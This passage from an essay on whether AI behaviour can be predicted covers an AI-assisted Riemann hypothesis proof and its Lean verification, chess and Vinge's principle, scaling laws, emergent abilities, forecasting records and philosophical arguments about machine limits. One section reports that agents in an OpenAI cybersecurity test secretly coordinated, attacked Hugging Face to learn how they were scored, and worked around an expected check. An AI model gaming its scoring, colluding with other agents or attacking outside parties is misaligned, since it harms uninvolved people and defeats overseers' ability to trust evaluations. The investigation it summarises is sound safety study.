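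Alpöge contributed more to the mathematics than people did to the unit distance proof. In his note, which Mowshowitz quotes, he says he thought of combining two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a matching situation for the real problem. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

His main example builds on an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for simpler number systems. Stepanov's method gives an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most 100 solutions.

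Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

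He released the proof as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and dozens of people compiled it. The day after he published it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. They had used four questions that Buzzard had set out eight days before the release:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Yes. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully. |
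| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people got the same output file. |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Yes. Two independent tools confirmed the match. |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | No. Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. |

The last question was a real concern because Lean's kernel had recently had a bug that could have let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. Two of the checkers have also been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that one checker took 28 minutes to check the whole proof and another took a little over three. He also confirmed that the proof relies only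 on Lean's three standard axioms.

According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the checks also covered the generalised hypothesis, but only for a family of functions named after the mathematician Dirichlet. Mathematicians have similar conjectures about wider families.

Lean's axioms and rules had been public for years and already determined that this proof existed, but people who knew them couldn't find it. In 1950, Turing described this gap between knowing facts and knowing their consequences.

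### Known ideas or new ones

Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine couldn't anticipate any mathematical truth. If she meant that a machine can't discover one before people do, the unit distance proof is a counterexample. But mathematicians disagree about how original the new proofs are.

Timothy Gowers, one of the nine people who wrote about the unit distance result, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, his first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This hint is only one bit of information, since the alternative is to look for a proof, but it helps more than one bit usually would because almost nobody believed there was a counterexample. A later hint would be to try number fields of increasing degree. He guesses that the complete list would be fairly short, and much shorter than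 the list for a famous 2010s proof of a related conjecture about distances. On this view, the model did well because it can draw on a vast amount of mathematics and spend time on ideas that seem unlikely to work.

Shankar judged the same proof differently and credited current models with "original ingenious ideas". The two views differ less than they seem to, because an idea can be short to state and still very hard to think of. Gowers himself would have recommended the paper for one of the best mathematics journals without hesitation. He also expected AI to soon solve many problems that people couldn't dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

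The Riemann proof may be such a case, but it is hard to tell. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis mostly combined things people had already toyed with, but at first glance he thought the Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to know how much of it was a deep conceptual advance and how much came from existing techniques. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's but says that some of the ideas in the simplified setting were new.

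Gowers's test can't settle this yet, because someone has to understand a proof well enough to know its main ideas before they can find the shortest set of hints for it.

The dispute also matters less for the argument from simple steps than it does for mathematicians. A chess program is superhuman if it beats the best players, even if every idea in its play is old. Similarly, a program that settles a question that generations of experts failed to settle has outperformed them at that task. The unit distance proof is the clearest evidence, because the model worked alone once it had the problem. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what the model could have done by itself, because it worked with an excellent mathematician.

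### A proof that nobody yet understands

Reading the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis at one line a second, without sleep, would take 201 days. Claude also wrote an explanation in ordinary language, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to post what he called "some massive unreadable travesty". According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he admitted publishing the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Buzzard, who helped to verify the proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians know it is correct but "don't know what the proof is".

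Eugenia Cheng, a mathematician and author, doesn't think a proof like this counts as mathematics. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares it to inventing a helicopter that can fly to the top of Everest and calling that mountaineering. She says the helicopter would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with climbing.

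Cheng's comparison is reasonable if the purpose of mathematics is for people to understand why things are true. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the concepts it gives them, and it is unclear whether AI can build new theories that provide such concepts. But her objection is about what the achievement is worth. A helicopter does reach the top, so the comparison still implies that AI has done something people had not.

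A proof can also become easier to understand after its discovery. A reader with graduate training in number theory can now follow the unit distance proof in only a few pages. Bloom thinks it showed mathematicians that number theory has more to offer geometry than they had suspected, though it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods used on the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument enormously.

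A human proof may also be possible. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft of more than 900 pages without AI, but he says it is far from ready and has many problems.

### Tasks without a proof checker

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, ran a test with a very different outcome. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent a method for training neural networks that would match a recent one by human researchers, which the models hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2%.

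If a model instead tries to invent a better method for training neural networks, each training experiment can be slow and expensive. The result may also improve by chance, so the model could keep a method that doesn't work.

People disagree about how far AI's success in mathematics will spread. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the skill needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, thinks the methods behind this success should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI.

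Both could be right. The article suggests that models might still struggle to plan a wedding, and nobody can test a wedding plan conclusively in advance. Improving AI is harder to classify, because experiments do produce scores, but these are often noisy and slow to arrive. The article suggests that this work may resemble the mathematics that models are already good at, but adds that nobody knows for sure.

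## What can be predicted about a system whose next move cannot be?

Some facts about a program may be predictable even when nobody can foresee its next step. Someone who knew only that Alpöge and Claude would succeed could have said exactly what their proof would prove without being able to write any of its 17 million lines. Similarly, people routinely trust a plumber to stop a leak without knowing which tool she will pick up first. Which facts are predictable depends on why the next step is hard to predict.

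### Noise and skill

Suppose a beginner watches two chess players, the world champion and someone who picks legal moves at random. She may be about equally bad at guessing either player's next move, but she can safely bet on the champion against almost anyone. The random player isn't aiming at anything, and nobody can predict which of two random players will win.

Noise is predictable on average. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads will almost certainly be between 498,500 and 501,500, because runs of heads and tails largely cancel out. This happens without any correction, since the next toss is still fifty-fifty even after ten heads in a row. A champion, by contrast, corrects for an opponent's unexpected reply by changing plan, and usually wins anyway.

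In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. He doesn't need to know where in the city they started, but he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the roads and plans well enough to get there.

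One reader objected that a pinball's path is just as hard to predict, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that you could work out that the ball would reach the bottom just from its chances of going left or right at each point. The same calculation fails for a chess champion, because you also have to know that he is trying to win. A pinball also differs from a system with a goal in how it responds to obstacles. It comes to rest somewhere else if you cover the hole, whereas a driver going to the airport finds another route if you close a road.

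A third reader compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when it will switch the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the room will stay close to 20°C. The comparison is fair, and it shows that a system needs very little intelligence to be predictable in this way. But a thermostat can correct for only one kind of disturbance, while a good driver can deal with roadworks, a flat tyre and a wrong turn.

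### Vinge's principle

If you could predict every move of a stronger chess player, you could play just as well by making those moves yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones when the task is too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An editor once told him that no one could write a story about a mind greater than a human one.

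The argument from simple steps relies on the same conditional. But Samuel's checkers program outplayed him, so it must have made moves he couldn't foresee.

As people become more confident that a chess program is strong, they become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they knew how it chose moves.

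You can be sure of a game's result while being unsure of every move that leads to it. An impostor could choose each move at random, using exactly the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. On any single turn, you would expect the same from both, but over a whole game you would bet on Deep Blue and against the impostor. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason you missed. If the impostor does, the move is probably a blunder. You can expect the same moves but different results only because you can't follow all the consequences of your guesses to the end of the game. With unlimited computing power and a copy of the program, you would know Deep Blue's moves for certain.

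The principle doesn't apply to simple games. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies, because people can play that game perfectly too.

It also assumes that the weaker player has no machine to help. A reader of the Arbital page objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper, and suspected that it was only faster than people, not better. The difference between faster and better hardly matters in an actual game, since calculating one move on paper would take longer than the player's lifetime. An amateur with a copy of the program on her own computer may well be able to predict its moves, but then she can also play as well as it does, so the conditional still holds and she is no longer the weaker player.

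Unpredictable moves alone aren't evidence of skill. Yudkowsky notes that a program might search options that people find hard to think about and still be worse than them overall. The program that beats KataGo with ring attacks but loses to amateurs roughly fits this description.

### Guessing half the moves

Vinge's principle is about predicting every move exactly, but weaker players can often predict some moves. Many chess moves are obvious, such as recapturing a queen, and a player in check may have only one legal move. A decent club player might guess a grandmaster's move half the time.

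A club player who correctly guesses half of a grandmaster's moves is not half as good as the grandmaster. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in a trillion, if the guesses are independent. About 20 of the 40 guesses will be wrong. Some of those will still be good moves, but if each wrong guess has a 5% chance of being a losing blunder, a club player who plays the guessed moves will make at least one losing blunder in 64% of games.

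DeepMind encountered this gap when it built AlphaGo. According to its 2016 paper in Nature, the network trained on human games predicted 57% of strong players' moves in games it hadn't seen. But without search, the network played well below the level of the people it imitated.

So the argument shows that a weaker player must mispredict some of a stronger player's moves, including some that matter, but not that all of them are unpredictable. A failed prediction may also mean very little, because when two moves are tied for best, you can guess the wrong one and still play perfectly.

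### Average loss

The most predictable thing about a language model is its average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token over a large amount of text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models get more weights, more data and more computing power. Such curves are called scaling laws. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

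loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The formula uses natural logarithms for the loss. The first term is the loss that would remain however much the model or its training data grew, presumably because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

Their largest test models had about 16 billion weights. They used the results to design a much larger one, Chinchilla, which needed about as much computing power to train as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher:

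| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The formula implied that Gopher was too big for its data, and Chinchilla did do better on most tests despite being a quarter of the size. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got noticeably different constants, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the shape of the curve. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a longer extrapolation, in which the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

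Nobody could have predicted the weights of these models, but their loss is predictable because it is an average over an enormous number of tokens. It is a coarse summary, like the ones Israeli and Goldenfeld used for cellular automata, and it leaves out nearly everything a user would want to know.

Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on adding three-digit numbers. A model that can't add might give the right token a probability of one in a thousand, which is a loss of about 6.9 on that token. If the model learns to add perfectly, its loss on those tokens falls to zero, but its average loss falls by less than 0.001. So a forecaster could predict the average loss to two decimal places without knowing whether the model can add.

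### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On arithmetic with short numbers, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion weights, when scores rose sharply. The paper listed dozens of similar cases, and many people took them as a warning that the next larger model might suddenly be able to do something dangerous.

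Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰:

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
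| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on the individual parts of an answer can rise steadily while the share of answers it gets entirely right stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which gave no credit for partly correct answers. When GPT-3's arithmetic was rescored by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was gradual. A harsh enough scoring method also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks.

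This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A bank transfer with nine of ten digits correct goes to the wrong account, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Some evidence also suggests that scoring doesn't cause every jump. In 2024 Du, Zeng and colleagues found that on several tests, even with smoother scores, models did no better than chance until their average loss fell below a certain level.

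It is hard to know in advance which measure will change smoothly as models grow. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. But its report also describes a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did well, so extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction.

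In 2026 the argument over the word "emergent" matters less than how well people can forecast scores, and here their record is fairly good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the best results that AI would achieve by the end of 2025:

| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
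| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The starting scores make the forecasts look a little more impressive than they were. While the survey was running, OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to about 72%. Most respondents also expected rapid progress, so they weren't a neutral sample.

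The same people did much worse at predicting AI's effects outside the tests. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but roughly 0.6% did.

A forecaster doesn't need to know which questions a model will get right to predict its test score, because the score averages over many questions. But no one has a formula that predicts from a model's loss what it will be able to do.

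### Why the same question gets different answers

Single answers from a language model also vary for reasons that have little to do with skill. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to the network's probabilities. A programmer can make the chatbot always take the most likely token instead. The calculation should then be deterministic, but in practice the same question can still get different answers.

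The cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of the variation to the way servers group requests. A server processes several users' questions together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chips add numbers, which can slightly change the result. One person's answer may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one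 ranks higher, and all the later text then builds on a different token.

Researchers asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After they rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were the same.

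The fix makes the model repeatable, which is useful for finding faults, but it only helps people predict answers they have already seen. Rule 30 is also perfectly repeatable, and this hasn't helped anyone predict its next million cells.

### How well people foresaw the results of 2026

Forecasters did badly on the most famous mathematical results of 2026. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions) interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of the year. The proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came out almost six weeks before the year ended.

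One such miss proves little, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But other forecasts were wrong in the same direction:

- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He adds that many people on the site don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.
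- Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said 35 days before the announcement that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and guessed "maybe 2050". The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* reports that he expected people and AI to solve it together, but with a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics.
- Claude itself, when someone asked it about a 40-day period, gave a proof a 0.05% chance and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its biggest mistake, according to Mowshowitz, was not to consider that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

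Everyone had read much the same news, so these misses aren't independent. They are still striking, because OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis before Tao made his guess. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said he had never expected to see even that weaker result in his lifetime, and called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

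Tao's prediction about the Navier–Stokes problem was much better. After Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results on related equations, he wrote that he saw no fundamental obstacle to extending the methods, and that he wouldn't be surprised if enough computing power and AI help achieved it, according to RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego*. He could see a route from known results to the answer, whereas for the Riemann hypothesis nobody had published one and he had to guess when someone would find an unknown idea.

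A forecast can depend as much on the exact wording of the question as on the mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by certain dates. In Reynolds's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that a solution would count only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognised it, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave a 2% chance by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The median forecast for 2030 was about 20% among both the panel's experts and its superforecasters.

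Under those rules, Mayland's 2% will probably look excellent, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. He was forecasting the institute's procedures as well as the mathematics. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) also depends on more than the mathematics. It requires an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so Alpöge's work with Claude wouldn't count. Its median forecast, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035.

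Mayland's figure for 2030 was higher mainly because he took seriously a remark by Demis Hassabis. Mayland, quoted by Reynolds, recalls Hassabis saying at the start of 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI, not DeepMind, solved one about 20 months later. Hassabis knew about research that most forecasters couldn't see, but company leaders also have reasons to be optimistic in public, so the panel may have been right to discount the remark.

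A few people did predict the Riemann proof. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won $200. In July 2026, a social media user called Myk wrote a story in which the proof arrived on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean community certified the actual proof. But in the same story, Gödel's theorem, which mathematicians have known to be true since 1931, is disproved the following February. With enough people posting dates, someone was likely to come close.

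P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After the announcement, the price on one prediction market for an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week. Mowshowitz thinks the original price was too low but the rise was an overreaction.

### Agents that aimed at the score

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, divided up work and assigned each other tasks. Around 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had nothing to do with their assignments.

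METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety group. As Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway, which led to the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the scoring worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

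The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One of the investigators later published a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Whether an observer could have foreseen any of this depends on what they thought the agents were trying to do. An observer who thought the agents were trying to do the exercises as set would have expected them to stop, or to report that some couldn't be done. One who thought they were trying to get a passing score by any means would have seen interference with the scoring as an obvious possibility, though the target and the scale of the cooperation would still have been hard to guess. Both observers would have expected the agents to solve tasks that were possible, since that is a good way to pass, so a record of good behaviour on those tasks couldn't have shown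 which observer was right.

The evidence about the agents' aims is good but incomplete. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 full records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. These were far too long for three people to read in six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

To predict what the agents would do, an observer would have had to know what they believed as well as what they were aiming for, just as Yudkowsky's friend has to know the roads. The agents expected the scoring software to check how they had reached their answers, and they put much of their work into getting around that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

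## Is there anything that no sequence of mechanical steps could do?

In one sense there is, because no program can work out for every program whether it will eventually stop. But nobody has shown that people can do this either, so this limit doesn't show that people can do more than machines. To show that machines must fall short of people, someone would have to identify something that people can do and no program could. Philosophers, biologists and cognitive scientists have proposed several candidates since 1961.

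### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. For any such system, he constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "this sentence can't be proved in this system". If the system proved G, G would be false. So a consistent system can't prove G, and G is therefore true.

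The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this to argue that the mind isn't a machine:

1. A machine has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, the machine can't produce its own G as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
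4. Therefore no machine can do everything a mind can do.

A programmer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the resulting machine would have a new G. Even a machine that kept adding such sentences forever would have one, because it would be adding them by a rule.

The mathematician Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if the argument works, the human mind isn't a computer, and no machine could have all of a person's cognitive abilities.

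Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He wrote that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free from such limits, that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out one machine hasn't beaten all machines at once. Lucas replied that he only needs to find a fault in whichever machine the mechanist chooses, because a mechanist claims that some particular machine is equivalent to a mind. This is a fair reply to Turing's last point, but it doesn't show that the human intellect is free from such limits.

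Step 3 is flawed because Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Mathematicians trust their usual axioms because they seem right and haven't led to a contradiction so far, but a machine could use the same evidence. Such trust can also be misplaced. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was part of common-sense thinking until it turned out to be inconsistent.

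The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including its G. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, like occasional faults in a machine, and that people give them up when they notice them. He added that someone whose thinking was really inconsistent would be prepared to say anything.

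Lucas's description fits most people fairly well, but a program can also correct its mistakes. The logician Hartley Rogers had proposed a machine that adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas thought Gödel's method would work on this machine too, because the machine would still be following rules. But Gödel's theorem requires a mechanical way to list the system's axioms without ever taking one back. If a machine can drop axioms, there may be no mechanical way to list the statements it will end up keeping, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It doesn't apply to a chatbot's sentences either, because they aren't theorems and some are false, even if the chip does the arithmetic perfectly.

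The philosopher C. H. Whiteley compared Lucas's argument to a "logical conjuring-trick" in a 1962 reply with the same title, *Minds, Machines and Godel*. He is known for the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which limits Lucas in the same way that G limits a machine. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. This doesn't show that other people have a different kind of mind from his.

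Even if Lucas was right, the limit would be very narrow. He called the question the machine cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial", and accepted that a machine might outdo people in nearly all other respects. His argument is therefore compatible with superhuman chess and the mathematical proofs of 2026.

### New uses for an engine block

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) bases its argument on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles an organism finds in its surroundings. An engine block is designed to drive a car, but someone could also use it as a paperweight, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. Nobody can list all its possible uses in advance or deduce one use from another.

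They argue that an algorithm works only with the categories and properties that its programmer has explicitly or implicitly defined. It can combine these in a huge number of ways, as a child can with Lego bricks, but it can't create new ones, as the child could by cutting up the bricks and taping the pieces together. They conclude that algorithms will never have fully general intelligence, since people and other organisms can create new categories and properties.

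They also consider a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block to use. It might discover by accident that the block is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that this mattered more than being able to push the block to the left. If the solution takes several steps, and none of them brings the robot measurably closer to its goal, the robot can find the solution only by luck.

A program needs a fixed set of basic elements, but this doesn't limit it to a fixed list of uses. GPT-2 XL's tokens can form about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens each. These include descriptions of nearly any use for an engine block that a person could explain in a paragraph, though nobody has listed those uses. People also write their explanations with just a few dozen letters and punctuation marks.

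A program also needn't rely on luck to find the right combination. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could deduce how to open the coconut with the engine block from the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They don't count this as discovering a new use, because the program already contained those facts. But a person who thinks of using the block probably relies on much the same knowledge. Language models learn many such general facts from text, without anyone writing a rule about engine blocks and coconuts.

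Programs have also exploited opportunities that nobody had in mind. For example, the evolved program that won at noughts and crosses used distant squares to make its opponents run out of memory. Roli and colleagues would probably reply that this possibility was implicit in the set-up, as they do about simulated organisms that become parasites. But if "implicit" covers everything that follows from the rules, that reply has the same weakness as Samuel's claim about what people put into a machine, and it doesn't limit what a program can discover.

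They anticipate the objection that deep learning finds patterns nobody has described, and answer that its designers still choose the data and what counts as success. That answer concerns where a machine's goals come from, but a program can still find better ways of achieving a goal than the person who chose it knows.

They extend their argument to mathematics, quoting Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found the light switch in each. They conclude that such insights aren't algorithmic. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that a program can either have this kind of insight or prove theorems without it.

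Shamai (2016), in *Creativity*, makes a simpler version of the argument about chess programs. He defines creativity as the ability to change one's own way of thinking, and says that machines can't be creative because they can't depart from the rules they were given. But a program can follow rules for changing its other rules, as Samuel's did when it learned checkers.

Roli and colleagues allow for powerful systems with "quite impressive and general abilities", and say that computers can surprise people at chess by calculating far more than a person can. They limit their conclusion to ordinary computers and leave open whether engineers could build general intelligence from living cells.

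### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who has worked in the AI industry, and the philosopher Barry Smith claim a much wider limit in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer.

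In this argument, the brain is a complex system, which means more than having many parts. Its elements and the ways they interact change over time, its boundaries aren't fixed, and its behaviour doesn't settle into a pattern with stable averages, so records of its past are an unreliable guide to its future. A computer can do well at tasks with stable rules or statistics, such as chess, but on this view it can't do what a mind does in an open-ended world.

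Much of the second premise may be true. Nobody can predict exactly what a particular person will say next week, and a few more measurements wouldn't change that. But a model can simulate realistic behaviour without predicting what a particular complex system will do. After a few weeks, a weather simulation no longer matches the actual weather, but it still produces plausible storms and cold fronts. Likewise, a program could hold a good conversation without predicting what any real person would have said.

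A machine also doesn't have to model a brain to do what a brain does. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without modelling his nervous system, and AlphaZero learned chess without using any human games. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion follows only if a machine must model the mind to match its abilities, and the machines that already outperform people at particular tasks weren't built as models of the mind.

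Their predictions about language have done badly. One chapter of the 2022 book is titled "Why machines will not master human language". ChatGPT came out a few months later, and programs now hold fluent conversations on almost any subject. That is hard to reconcile with a mathematical barrier to open-ended conversation, though critics can dispute whether it amounts to mastery. The 2025 second edition kept the book's main thesis.

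### Learning to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. They also accept that a program exists that behaves like a person. Their claim is that no practical method can find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her program has to fit within a given size, but it only has to behave like a person slightly more often than chance. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible actions would be human-like in each situation, it has to choose one of those 10 slightly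 more than 1% of the time. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

Their theorem is that this task is still intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows far faster than the complexity of the situations. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given sample questions with their yes-or-no answers, the problem is to determine whether a small, efficient program can predict every answer or no program of that size can do noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

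Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Run the method several times on the samples, treating each question as a situation and each answer as a behaviour.
2. Test the resulting programs on new samples.
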